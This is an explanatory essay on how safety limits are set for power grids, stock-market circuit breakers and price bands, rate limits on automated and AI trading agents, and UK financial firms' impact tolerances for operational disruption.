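Suppose a certain failure would leave customers without 500 MWh of electricity, and each missing MWh costs them €10,000, for a total of €5 million. If the chance of that failure on a calm day is 1 in 100,000 each hour, the expected harm is €50 an hour. If running extra power plants as a precaution costs €2,000 an hour, following N-1 costs 40 times as much as the harm it prevents. In a storm, the chance of failure might rise to 1 in 1,000, and the expected harm to €5,000 an hour. The precaution would then cost less than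 half as much as the harm it prevents, and it may be worth preparing for a second failure too.

GARPUR, a European research project that ran from 2013 to 2017, turned this reasoning into a method. Operators would choose the actions with the lowest expected total cost, including the cost of interruptions to customers. They would also have to keep the probability of an unacceptable outcome, such as a widespread blackout, below a set ceiling. Without the ceiling, operators who considered only cost might accept a small chance of a catastrophe in return for steady savings. To make the calculation manageable, they could ignore failures whose combined risk was small enough.

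Defenders of N-1 reply that the probabilities are hard to know. Operators have plenty of data on lightning strikes but very little on three plants disconnecting together or a relay with a setting nobody has checked. An error in such a probability directly changes the estimate of expected harm. If the true chance on the calm day were 1 in 1,000, operators following the method would have saved €2,000 an hour and accepted €5,000 of expected harm. N-1 needs no failure rates, and a regulator can easily check whether an operator has complied.

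Operators could combine the two approaches by keeping N-1 as a minimum and using probabilities to decide when to go beyond it, for example before a storm. European law already requires them to consider some multiple failures with a common cause when weather or other conditions make them more likely. Replacing N-1 entirely would be harder to justify, because the probabilities are least reliable for the failures that do the most damage.

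### Does extra capacity get used up?

In a series of papers from around 2000, the researchers Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras and David Newman argued that opposing pressures keep a power grid close to a critical point, where a small failure can sometimes spread across the whole system. As demand grows and companies try to use their equipment fully, the grid gradually loses its spare capacity. Blackouts then prompt engineers to strengthen the weak parts, and demand starts to fill the new capacity.

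Their computer model reproduces this process. Demand rises slightly each simulated day, and random faults disconnect lines, which may cause the remaining lines to overload and fail in turn. After a blackout, engineers upgrade the lines that overloaded. Over many simulated years, the grid settles near the critical point. In some versions, measures that prevented small blackouts made large ones more frequent, because the grid ran closer to its limits between blackouts.

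The main real-world evidence is the size of past blackouts. *Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics of electric power system* (2020) summarises the finding that North American blackout sizes have a power-law tail, which means very large blackouts are much more common than they would be if components failed independently. If blackouts ten times as large are a tenth as frequent, they do as much total damage as the smaller ones.

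That pattern fits the theory but does not prove it. Storms vary enormously in size, and very large ones could cause very large blackouts even in a grid that never drifted. Engineers also strengthen lines before they fail, which is the purpose of the annual studies.

N-1 offers some protection against the drift, because it sets the margin in relation to current demand. If demand in the city with two lines grows from 100 to 130 MW, the planner must add capacity even though nothing has failed. A third line raises the limit to 200 MW and leaves 70 MW to spare. The rule does not require the city to keep that spare 70 MW, and once demand reaches 200 MW the city is back at the minimum. The argument about drift is therefore strong as a warning that voluntary surplus will not last, but weaker against a margin that regulators measure and enforce every year. It also applies to margins that the rule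 measures badly, as in Spain in April 2025, which had enough lines and power plants but very few plants that could control voltage.

### Data centres that disconnect together

Large groups of customers are now disconnecting from American grids at the same time, which can be as dangerous as losing generators. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a 230 kV line in Virginia led about 1,500 MW of data centre load to switch to backup power. NERC says operators had not anticipated this loss of load. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counted about 60 loads of 2 to 85 MW each, none of them large enough to disrupt the grid alone. A similar loss followed in February 2025.

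The largest such event came at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC, reports that a mechanical failure disabled one 230 kV line in northern Virginia. Protective equipment correctly disconnected the line, but data centres drawing 2,970 MW also disconnected. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW of demand to disconnect. Demand across PJM fell by 3,779 MW, nearly 4%. These figures are preliminary, and the two disconnections add up to slightly more than the overall fall.

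Generation exceeded the remaining demand, so the grid's frequency rose from its normal 60 Hz to 60.092 Hz (Wharton, 2026, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*). It had reached 60.047 Hz in the 2024 event. PJM cut generation and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, with no significant effect on reliability. But the second wave spread much like the Spanish collapse, with each disconnection raising the voltage for those still connected.

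The loss of a single line is the most ordinary failure in an N-1 study. NERC's planning standard treats the loss of a large load centre as an extreme event, which planners only have to study. In Virginia, the loss of a line caused the loss of a large load centre. A planner who assumed customers would stay connected when a line failed would not have predicted this.

Each data centre's protection settings were sensible on their own. POWER Magazine explains that switching to batteries costs an operator almost nothing, while losing a rack of servers is very expensive, so designers choose cautious settings. Companies then copied these designs from campus to campus, and whole groups of sites now react to the same small disturbance. Tightening the limit that protects each part can therefore reduce the safety margin of the whole system. PJM had the same problem with wind and solar plants and approved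 voluntary guidelines for them in 2019.

US regulators had started to act shortly before the July event. On 16 July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for "computational loads", including data centres and cryptocurrency mines, by the end of the year. NERC's draft passed its final industry ballot in October. The draft covers sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kV or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to the commission in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

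The first standards mainly cover the conditions for connecting a site and the data planners need to model it. Wharton says they will not set the minimum disturbance during which a data centre must stay connected. NERC expects to add that requirement in 2027. In the meantime, planners will at least learn the voltages at which large sites disconnect, and can include those settings when they simulate the loss of a line.

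## Trading halts, price bands and rate limits on automated activity

Stock exchanges use "circuit breaker", a term from electrical engineering, for a rule that automatically stops trading when prices move by a set amount. Regulators also confine each share's price to a moving band and require brokers to block orders that exceed preset limits. These rules resemble speed limits, and they cover software that trades too fast for a person to check each order. But traders who expect a halt can act before it starts, while the force a pedestrian's bones can take stays the same whatever the speed limit.

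### How a market-wide halt works

US exchanges stop all share trading when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, falls far enough below its previous close. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) lists the current triggers.

| Fall from the previous close | When the trigger applies | Length of the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m., once a day | At least 15 minutes |
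| 13% | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m., once a day | At least 15 minutes |
| 20% | Any time in the trading day | Rest of the day |

If the index closes at 6,000 on Monday, Tuesday's triggers are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800.

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges and several large trading firms, describes the process. A central data processor calculates the three trigger values each morning and checks the index every second. When the index crosses a trigger, the processor alerts the exchanges, which halt more than 9,000 securities. After 15 minutes, the exchange that lists each share holds an auction of buy and sell orders to set a single reopening price. Other exchanges wait for that auction before trading the share again. In March 2020 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which trades futures on the index, still learned of each halt on a conference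 call and stopped about a minute late, after some 4,400 contracts had changed hands.

A notice in the Federal Register (2011) calls the halts a "speed bump" for very rapid declines and says they should not keep prices from reaching a new level. Yet the halts depend on how far prices have fallen since the day before, not how fast. On 16 March 2020 the index was down 7% one second after the opening, and two days later it reached a 7% loss after falling for about two hours. Trading stopped for 15 minutes both times. The measurement also restarts every day, so a large fall spread over two days may not trigger a halt. In April 2025, after the US announced new tariffs, the index fell by about 5% one day and 6% the next, more than 10% in total, and trading was not halted.

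### Where the 7%, 13% and 20% came from

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by 22.6%. A presidential task force concluded that the market's disorder had acted as an improvised circuit breaker, or trading halt, which reflected "natural limits to market liquidity". Liquidity is the ability to trade quickly without moving the price much. The task force thought it better to plan halts in advance than to let disorder cause them.

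So the idea began with something like a tolerance limit. The numbers have a different history.

| Start | Triggers | What prompted the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points on the Dow (12% and 19% at the time) | The 1987 crash |
| January 1997 | 350 and 550 points (5.4% and 8.5%) | The Dow had risen, so the old triggers had become small falls |
| April 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% on the Dow | The first halts, in October 1997 |
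| 2013, approved in 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% on the S&P 500 | The flash crash of May 2010 |

The first triggers were fixed in points, so they became tighter as the Dow rose over the next eight years. By January 1997 a fall of 250 points would have been less than 4%. Even the higher triggers soon proved too low. On 27 October 1997 they halted trading after a fall of 4.54%, although the market had seen falls of that size on 11 earlier days since 1945. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, found little evidence that liquidity had been running out. When trading resumed after half an hour, the Dow lost another 200 points within 24 minutes, and the exchanges closed for the day.

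Regulators and exchanges met the following month and agreed that the triggers should be higher, but reached no consensus on the specifics, according to a 1998 letter kept by the SEC Historical Society. The triggers eventually adopted were too high for the flash crash. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow dropped about 9%, short of the 10% trigger, and rebounded within minutes. Even a 10% drop would not have halted trading, because that trigger did not apply after 2:30 p.m. An advisory committee recommended revising the percentages, and the exchanges took up its advice "with some modifications", according to a filing on Justia (2011). In the Working Group's account, the industry in effect "split the difference" between triggers that had been too low and ones that had been too high.

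Nothing in this history suggests that the percentages came from a measured limit of traders or of the systems that process their orders. The Working Group did check how often the 7% trigger would have operated, and found that the index had fallen at least that far below the previous close on only 16 days between 1962 and its report. This count shows that halts would be rare, but it doesn't give the probability that trading breaks down at each size of fall, which a risk curve for markets would need.

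The length of the halts has a firmer basis, because anyone can time how long it takes to collect orders and reopen, and the industry rehearses halts four times a year. Exchanges halved the length in 1996 because they and the brokers had become faster at handling a flood of one-sided orders. They cut it to 15 minutes after the flash crash because markets had become faster still.

### Price bands on single shares

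The flash crash was much worse for some shares than for the index. About 14% of securities fell at least 10% below their price at 2:40 p.m., and some traded for one cent. Exchanges first introduced pauses for individual shares and then replaced them with price bands, under a system called limit up-limit down, according to the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019).

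The LULD Plan bases each band on a reference price, normally the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. For a large company's share with a reference price of $25, the band is 5% either way, from $23.75 to $26.25. Nobody may trade outside it. If sellers push the lowest asking price down to $23.75, a 15-second limit state begins. Trading continues if, within those 15 seconds, buyers take all the shares on offer at that price or the sellers withdraw them. Otherwise the listing exchange pauses trading in the share for five minutes. Most smaller companies have bands of 10%, and very cheap shares have wider ones. For large companies, the bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day.

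These bands are closer to a speed limit than the market-wide halts are, because the reference price follows the market. A share that falls steadily by 0.5% a minute loses about a quarter of its value in an hour but never touches a 5% band, because it stays only 1% to 3% below its recent average. It would have to fall by roughly 2% a minute to hit the band.

Prices reach the bands every day. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses in 2025. Pauses rose 22.5% from the year before. About one limit state in nine led to a pause. In the rest, buyers appeared or sellers withdrew within 15 seconds.

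Pausing trading in one share can also disrupt trading in others. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Dealers normally keep a fund's price in line with the shares it owns by buying one and selling the other, but they cannot do this while either is paused. As with the protective settings at the data centres in Virginia, pauses that protected individual shares and funds made the market as a whole less stable.

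The newest price bands apply to overnight trading, which American exchanges were due to begin on 6 December 2026, from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Overnight trading through brokers and private venues had grown from 0.1% of all trading in 2021 to 0.8% in the second quarter of 2026, and prices can jump with so few traders. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) bases each share's band on two prices, the official close and the last sale at 7:45 p.m. The lower limit is 20% below the lower price, and the upper limit is 20% above the higher one. For a share that closed at $50 and sold for $46 in the evening, the band runs from $36.80 to $60. The band stays fixed all night, and reaching either limit does not trigger an automatic pause.

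The exchanges chose 20% for the overnight price bands because private night venues already used it. FindKnowDo's *Exchanges Propose Price-Band Protections for Overnight Stock Trading* reports that they also estimated the bands would affect less than 0.1% of volume. They will propose permanent bands once they have data on overnight trading. The first limit therefore follows existing practice, and the exchanges will adjust it with experience. This is reasonable for a market with almost no record, but it differs from starting with a measured tolerance.

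### Stopping one firm's orders

Price rules act only after prices have moved, but other controls check orders before they reach the market. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block erroneous orders, duplicate orders and orders that would exceed preset credit and capital thresholds (WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*).

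Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, became the first company punished under the rule. According to SEC (2013), the firm moved a piece of code in its order router in 2005 and broke an old function that it no longer used but had not deleted. In late July 2012 it installed new code incorrectly, and on the morning of 1 August some customer orders set off the broken function. The router no longer detected when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. Within 45 minutes it sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212.

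Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, according to the SEC order that Courthouse News quotes. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Market-wide halts gave no protection because Knight was buying some shares and selling others in similar amounts. Staff had received 97 automated emails about the fault before the market opened but did not act on them.

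Simple limits would have caught the error. The SEC noted that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. If the firm had allowed at most 100 outgoing orders for each customer order, the router would have stopped by its 21,200th order, or after 14 seconds at its average rate. Knight's financial controls could not stop the router because the account where the unwanted shares piled up was not linked to the automated limits on the firm's total exposure.

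Several exchanges introduced kill switches after Knight's losses, so that a firm or the exchange could cut off a malfunctioning system. European rules in force since 2018 require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. A kill switch stops further trading but leaves the firm holding whatever it has already bought, so the limit on exposure matters more.

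That limit can also be based on the loss the firm can survive, which is measurable. If a firm can afford to lose $30 million and thinks its holdings could fall 10% before it manages to sell them, it should hold no more than $300 million of shares. The 10% is an estimate that may prove wrong in a crisis, but the firm can find its capital in its accounts and set the limit before anything has gone wrong.

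### Did the halts of March 2020 help?

As Covid-19 spread, the 7% trigger halted American trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. The Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. Every S&P 500 stock resumed trading within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The opening and reopening auctions together handled about as many shares as ordinary opening auctions in January. Prices fluctuated less from second to second after trading resumed.

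The evidence that the halts calmed prices is weaker than it looks. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, when prices are usually most volatile, so prices would probably have steadied anyway. Prices also fell further after every halt, to lows between 8% and 12.2% below the previous close. This doesn't necessarily count against the halts, which are meant to give people time to think, not to prop up prices. But the Working Group consisted of exchanges that run the halts, advised by firms that trade on those exchanges, and it did not estimate what would have happened without the halts.

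Such an estimate is difficult because a market-wide halt stops every American share at once, leaving none to compare. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* attempts one with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change around an event with the change in a comparison group. It finds that prices became more volatile immediately after reopening and that the gap between buying and selling prices widened. Trading volume also rose, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen most. In *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' own trade group, reports that its study of the same halts also found wider gaps, but that selling pressure eased and returns steadied (Investment Executive). Both studies suggest that the halts brought buyers back but made trading more expensive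 for a while.

### China's four days with a circuit breaker

After large price swings in 2015, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. A 5% fall in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached both limits, the second seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached both again, and the market closed for the day half an hour after it opened. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

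Subrahmanyam (1994) had already shown, in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, that people who expect a halt may trade earlier, which can make prices swing more. Researchers call this the magnet effect, because the trigger seems to attract the price. A bank run is similar, because depositors hurry to withdraw before others do.

The effect can occur without panic. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) models a market with no technical faults and two kinds of investor, one more optimistic than the other. The optimists borrow money to buy extra shares. This is fairly safe while they can sell at any time, but once a halt closes the market they can't sell, and a further fall could leave them unable to repay. They therefore sell some of their shares as the price nears the level that triggers a halt. Their selling pushes the price down further and makes it more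 volatile, so the price is more likely to reach that level than it would be without the rule.

The model implies that past data from a market without a breaker will understate how often the breaker will operate, so a regulator who relies on them may set the trigger too tight. Crash researchers don't have this problem, because the force that breaks a leg is the same before and after an authority lowers the speed limit. Drivers do react to new rules and roads, but on Sweden's 2+1 roads speeds rose by only about 2 km/h, while China's circuit breaker lasted four days.

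A later version, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), tests the model against American prices. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers used individual trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest trigger at each moment. As it got closer, volatility and trading rose, and sharp falls became more likely than sharp rises. But bad news also brings the market closer to the trigger and makes traders nervous, so the trigger's own effect is hard to isolate. There are also few days to study. The Working Group counted only five days since the current bands came in on which the index fell at least 6%, all between 9 and 18 March 2020.

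The Working Group saw no magnet effect at 7% or 13%, noting that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching 13%. But a magnet effect only makes a trigger more likely to operate, so these two days are weak evidence against it.

*Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) uses a much larger sample of 3,271 interruptions in single shares on two European exchanges. Trading slowed as prices approached the trigger, and prices that had been falling began to recover. The short length of European interruptions may explain why these results differ from those of Chen and colleagues. An investor who cannot sell for a few minutes has much less reason to rush than one who may be locked in until the next day. China's second trigger closed the market for the day and was only two percentage points below the first, so the first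 halt served as a 15-minute warning. The most similar American trigger, at 20%, has never operated, and the Working Group draws no conclusion about a magnet effect there.

Halts may be worthwhile even if they attract some selling. Chen and colleagues found that a circuit breaker leaves investors worse off overall when they trade mainly to share risk, but can leave them better off when they trade on irrational beliefs.

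Price limits can also just postpone a fall. If bad news makes a share worth $85 instead of $100 and the rules allow a drop of only 10% a day, it will close at $90 and lose the other $5 the next day. *Retained hidden excess generates memory in price-limited markets* (2026) models the part of a price change that the limit delays, and compares its predictions with roughly a million daily observations from India, where individual shares have such limits. A risk curve drawn from prices under these limits would have to account for the delayed part of each fall.

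### Slowing trading on purpose

Some economists would rather slow trading all the time than stop it in emergencies. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim argued in 2015 that continuous trading rewards tiny speed advantages. When the price of S&P 500 futures changes in Chicago, a fund in New York that tracks the same index is briefly mispriced, and the fastest firm takes the profit. They found that as firms spent heavily on speed, the median duration of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each stayed about the same.

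"The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race" (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then matches them all at one price. A firm that is a thousandth of a second faster than its rivals would gain an advantage only when news arrived in the last thousandth of a second of a batch, or about 1% of the time. Otherwise, firms would compete on price. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches of several seconds until it moved to continuous trading in March 2020, so the design is workable, although an exchange may not want to keep it.

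IEX, an American exchange, uses a speed bump instead. It sends incoming orders through about 61 km of coiled fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). This gives IEX time to receive the latest prices from other exchanges and update its customers' orders before a faster firm can trade against an out-of-date price. IEX could calculate the delay it needed from the distances between data centres and the speed of light in glass, so the limit has a firmer physical basis than most in finance. But it protects against only this tactic. The delay is far too short for a person to notice an error, and it would hardly have slowed Knight's router over 45 minutes.

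### From bank cards to AI agents

Banks have long limited automated activity outside the stock market with velocity checks, which track how often someone uses a card, how much they spend and where. A bank might block a card used for ten purchases within a minute, or in both London and New York within an hour. The second check is a speed limit, because nobody can travel the 5,600 km between those cities in an hour.

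Limits on amounts involve more bargaining. European rules allow contactless payments of up to €50 without a PIN or similar check. The bank must require a check when payments since the last one total more than €150 or, if it counts payments instead, after five in a row. A thief can therefore take €150 under one method and €250 under the other. For small online payments, the European Banking Authority first proposed a limit of €10, then raised it to €30 after a public consultation. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to let customers cap their own instant transfers, per payment or per day. Customers can set this cap according to what their household could afford to lose. But fraudsters adapt to these limits as well, for instance by testing many stolen cards a few times each instead of one card many times.

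AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping or trading with little supervision, already face some of the same limits. The market access rule applies to every order that a broker sends to an exchange, whether a person or an AI system chose it. Payment companies have added controls for agents that shop. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, lets a user sign a digital mandate that states what the agent may buy and at what price. Stripe, a payments company, issues agents payment tokens that work only with a specific seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time. These controls limit how much money a mistake can lose, but not how quickly the agent can reach that limit.

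Online services also limit how fast software may call them. A common method gives each user an allowance of *B* calls that refills at *r* calls a second, so a user can make at most *B* + *rt* calls in *t* seconds. An allowance of 100 and a refill of 10 a second permit 27,100 calls in 45 minutes, compared with the 4 million orders that Knight's router sent. Engineers can measure how many calls their servers can handle by sending test traffic until the service slows down. Among limits on automated activity, this load test is the closest equivalent to a crash test. But the limit usually applies to each account, so 1,000 agents with separate accounts could together make 27.1 million calls in the same time.

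Agents that react alike pose the same problem in markets. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) simulates markets with hundreds of language-model trading agents and exposes them to sudden price falls and a false headline. A hard limit, which makes an agent stop trading once it has lost 3% of a full position, kept the agents from worsening the price falls. The agent must also keep what it holds, because many agents selling at once would deepen the fall.

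Tighter limits caused more false halts. One control halts the agents when prices move unusually far. With the threshold at three standard deviations (a measure of normal variation), it halted 400 agents running on Google's Gemini an average of 2.4 times per calm hour, when no halt was needed. Raising the threshold to five reduced this to 1.5 but gave less protection. For 400 agents running on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, the same change reduced false halts from 0.6 an hour to 0.2. A threshold that suits one model may therefore be wrong for another, including its own successor.

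The false headline was harder to guard against. It had no effect if every agent waited for a second source before acting. But when this check failed for a random quarter of 800 agents, the market crashed in 80% to 100% of runs, and when it failed for half of 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs. Both cases left about 200 agents acting on the same false news, which was enough to crash the simulated market however many others waited.

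## Banks that must state how much disruption their services can take

British regulators require banks, insurers, exchanges and payment firms to state how much disruption each of their important services can take before the harm becomes intolerable. The regulators call this limit an impact tolerance, and each firm sets its own. The requirement is an unusually direct attempt to set tolerance limits for institutions.

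Two regulators enforce the rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the safety of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) protects customers and keeps markets orderly. They published the rules in March 2021 and brought them into force a year later. Firms then had until 31 March 2025 to make sure they could stay within their tolerances.

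### Assuming that services will fail

In its supervisory statement SS1/21, the PRA tells firms to assume a disruption has already happened, and to ignore its cause and probability when they set a tolerance. Grid operators who follow the N-1 criterion likewise prepare to lose a line even if it rarely fails. Customers can manage without payments for about as long after a fire as after a botched software update, so a bank can set a tolerance that covers kinds of failure it has never had.

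A firm first lists its important services. Each must have users outside the firm, so payroll doesn't count. Each must also be specific. The FCA's *Building operational resilience* (2021) treats online access to a mortgage account and telephone mortgage banking as two separate services, and "mortgages" as too broad.

The firm then sets an impact tolerance for each service. It must state a length of time and can add other measures, such as the number of interrupted transactions. The PRA suggests imagining that the service is down for a certain period, judging the harm, and considering a longer period if the harm is tolerable. If the firm concludes that an outage of five days would threaten the country's financial stability, its tolerance must be within five days. The limit has to hold at the busiest times as well as on ordinary days.

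Firms that answer to both regulators may need two tolerances for one service. In a PRA example, a firm that holds securities for investors judges that a disruption will leave its clients unable to settle trades after six hours, and will threaten the firm's own safety after eight by damaging its reputation. The firm can concentrate on meeting the six-hour limit, provided it can show that its plans also work for the eight-hour one.

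Next, the firm maps the people, processes, technology, buildings and information behind each service, including those of its suppliers. If a supplier fails, the firm is still responsible for staying within its tolerance.

The firm then tests whether it could stay within its tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios. The FCA's *SYSC 15A Operational resilience* requires this testing. The accompanying guidance says firms should consider corrupted data, the loss of buildings or key staff, the loss of a supplier, disruption at other firms and the loss of technology. Testers can make a scenario harder by removing more resources or removing them for longer. The PRA also wants firms to run some tests they expect to fail, so that managers learn where the service breaks down. The firm must fix the weaknesses it finds and test again.

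The method depends on probability again at this stage, because someone has to decide which scenarios are plausible. The PRA doesn't expect firms to withstand every disruption, and it accepts that some could not stay within their tolerances if national power or telecommunications failed. Past incidents and near misses can help firms choose scenarios, but they don't determine the tolerance.

A tolerance also applies to each disruption separately. A bank with a 24-hour limit could have a 20-hour outage every week without breaching it, although other rules require the bank to make outages less likely. A firm should sometimes exceed its limit on purpose, for example if restarting a service would spread a computer virus.

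### An illustrative example

The bank and figures in this example are imaginary. The bank sends customers' scheduled payments, such as rent, bills and wages, at a steady 10,000 an hour, or 240,000 a day. On paydays it sends twice as many.

Managers judge that a delay of a few hours would inconvenience customers. A delay of half a day would leave some customers with late fees, which the bank could refund. After a full day, people without savings might go without food or medicine, and a later refund would not undo that harm. The bank therefore sets a tolerance of 24 hours. It also sets a limit of 240,000 late payments, because its staff could not help more customers than that in time. On a payday, a delay would reach this limit after 12 hours.

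The system has to be working again well before then, because payments pile up during an outage and stay late until the bank clears the queue. The FCA's *Operational resilience*, a set of observations from before the 2025 deadline, also distinguishes the time a firm takes to restore a service from its impact tolerance.

Suppose the bank's system can process 40,000 payments an hour. On an ordinary day 10,000 payments arrive each hour, so an outage of *R* hours leaves 10,000*R* waiting. Once the system is running again, the queue shrinks by 30,000 an hour and takes *R*/3 hours to clear. The whole disruption lasts 4*R*/3 hours, which reaches 24 hours when *R* is 18. On a payday the queue grows by 20,000 an hour during the outage and shrinks by 20,000 an hour afterwards, so it takes as long to clear as the outage lasted.

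| | Ordinary day | Payday |
|---|---|---|
| New payments per hour | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Time until 240,000 payments are late | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| Longest outage that leaves time to clear the queue | 18 hours | 6 hours |

Demand only doubles, but the time available for repairs falls by two thirds.

The bank's map shows that the service depends on its payment software, a data centre, a cloud company that stores the backups, a supplier that screens payments for fraud, and eight employees who review flagged payments. In one test, attackers corrupt the payment records. Staff need ten hours to restore the backup and another five to check it, so the bank would pass on an ordinary day but fail on a payday. Faster processing alone would not be enough, because even if the system could clear the queue instantly, the bank would have only 12 hours to restore and check the backup. The bank builds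 a standby system that staff can switch to within five hours, then repeats the test. Until the standby is ready, it arranges to send wages through another bank in an emergency.

### Who decides what is intolerable?

Several firms asked the FCA to define "intolerable harm" and to publish benchmarks for each sector. The FCA declined to define it because it thought what counts as intolerable would vary between firms and sectors. It listed factors to consider, including how many customers are affected, how vulnerable they are, how much money they lose and whether the trouble could spread to other firms. It also described intolerable harm as something customers "cannot easily recover" from, and as much more severe than inconvenience or ordinary harm.

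The Lloyd's Market Association's *Indicators of Harm* (2025) gives insurers a scale for sorting the effects of an outage. An inconvenience is short and costs customers no money. Harm means that some customers have complained, but the firm can put their finances right. More severe harm includes distress and a threat to the firm's own safety. Insurers still have to judge at what point an outage would reach each level.

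The firm's managers set its impact tolerance, and its board approves it. Someone using an injury curve also has to choose an acceptable risk, but researchers have measured how the risk rises with speed. A firm setting an impact tolerance usually has to judge both how harm grows during an outage and how much harm is too much.

In *What will operational resilience look like going forward*, a speech on behalf of the PRA, Mackinnon (2022) reported that some firms' tolerances for disruption to CHAPS payments ranged from two days to two weeks. CHAPS is the British system for large same-day payments, including those for house purchases.

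Some of that range may be legitimate. These tolerances concerned each firm's own safety, and a bank that makes few CHAPS payments could survive a longer outage than one whose main clients depend on them. *Operational resilience* (2021), a joint summary by the Bank of England, the FCA and the PRA, says firms may reach different tolerances for similar services because their clients differ. But Mackinnon expected "challenging conversations" about the differences and said firms would have to justify their figures.

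Firms could measure more than they do. After each outage, a bank could count the customers who missed a rent payment or needed emergency help, and compare the numbers with the length of the outage. It could also survey customers to find out how many have a second account or enough cash for several days. According to *FCA publishes insights and observations on operational resilience a year on*, a briefing by the law firm HFW, the FCA has praised firms that use tests and real incidents to adjust their tolerances. Long outages are rare, so a curve of harm against outage length would be least reliable near the limit. It would also become outdated if people stopped carrying cash.

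### What the FCA found a year after the deadline

The FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026), published on 27 March, reports good progress, based on firms' written self-assessments. Firms had invested in standby data centres and in backups that attackers cannot alter, and some had tested their defences jointly with suppliers. HFW adds that the better firms used explicit thresholds for harm, combined time limits with other measures, and tested scenarios that would breach their tolerances.

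The maps were weaker, with some firms concentrating on technology and neglecting people, buildings and suppliers. According to Covington, another law firm, the FCA warned that gaps in mapping suppliers can keep firms from finding and fixing weaknesses. In the imaginary bank, managers who left the fraud-screening supplier off the map might restore every computer on time and still be unable to send a payment.

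Some firms said they could recover from any scenario, but had no evidence of sufficient testing. The FCA questioned how their boards could have approved that statement. Others reported few or no weaknesses but gave the FCA too little information to tell whether they had looked properly. A firm that reports a failed test may therefore be better prepared than one that reports none.

Most importantly, the FCA recognised that many firms would find it "a complex challenge" to stay within their tolerances in some scenarios, particularly a severe cyberattack or a major outage at a supplier. It called such events plausible, citing the 2025 outages at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare and the attacks on Jaguar, M&S and the Co-op. The rules required firms to be ready for severe but plausible disruption by March 2025. The FCA says firms had gained assurance by then that they could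 recover in time, but that is hard to reconcile with its view that many would still struggle to stay within their tolerances in such events.

### What frontier AI changes

In May 2026 the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury warned firms about frontier AI, the most capable models. They said current models can already do more in cyber security than a skilled practitioner could, and work much faster (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Firms must take action to prevent AI-driven attacks*).

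The FCA then asked firms how they were using these models and preparing for them, and published the answers in September. Firms said AI was helping them find software flaws faster than they could respond. The models could also combine several minor flaws into a serious route of attack, which older testing methods might have missed. Several firms described frontier AI as a stress test of their defences, because it exposed poor maps of suppliers and systems, weak access controls and slow repairs. They still relied on human experts to decide which findings were real and which mattered most.

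The review introduced no new rules and did not ask firms to revise their tolerances. Many may not need to, because a family can manage without its bank account for just as long whether a person or an AI system caused the outage. The test results are more likely to be out of date than the tolerances. Suppose the imaginary bank's test assumed that attackers would corrupt the main payment records but not the standby system. If an AI model can link minor flaws to reach both, the bank can no longer rely on having passed.

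Some tolerances may be too long, however, because they assume that customers can go elsewhere. Before the 2025 deadline, the FCA found that a few firms had left services off their lists because they expected competitors to serve their customers during an outage. That won't work if one attack disables a supplier that several banks share. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) warns that advances in AI are connecting financial firms more closely through common technologies and providers.

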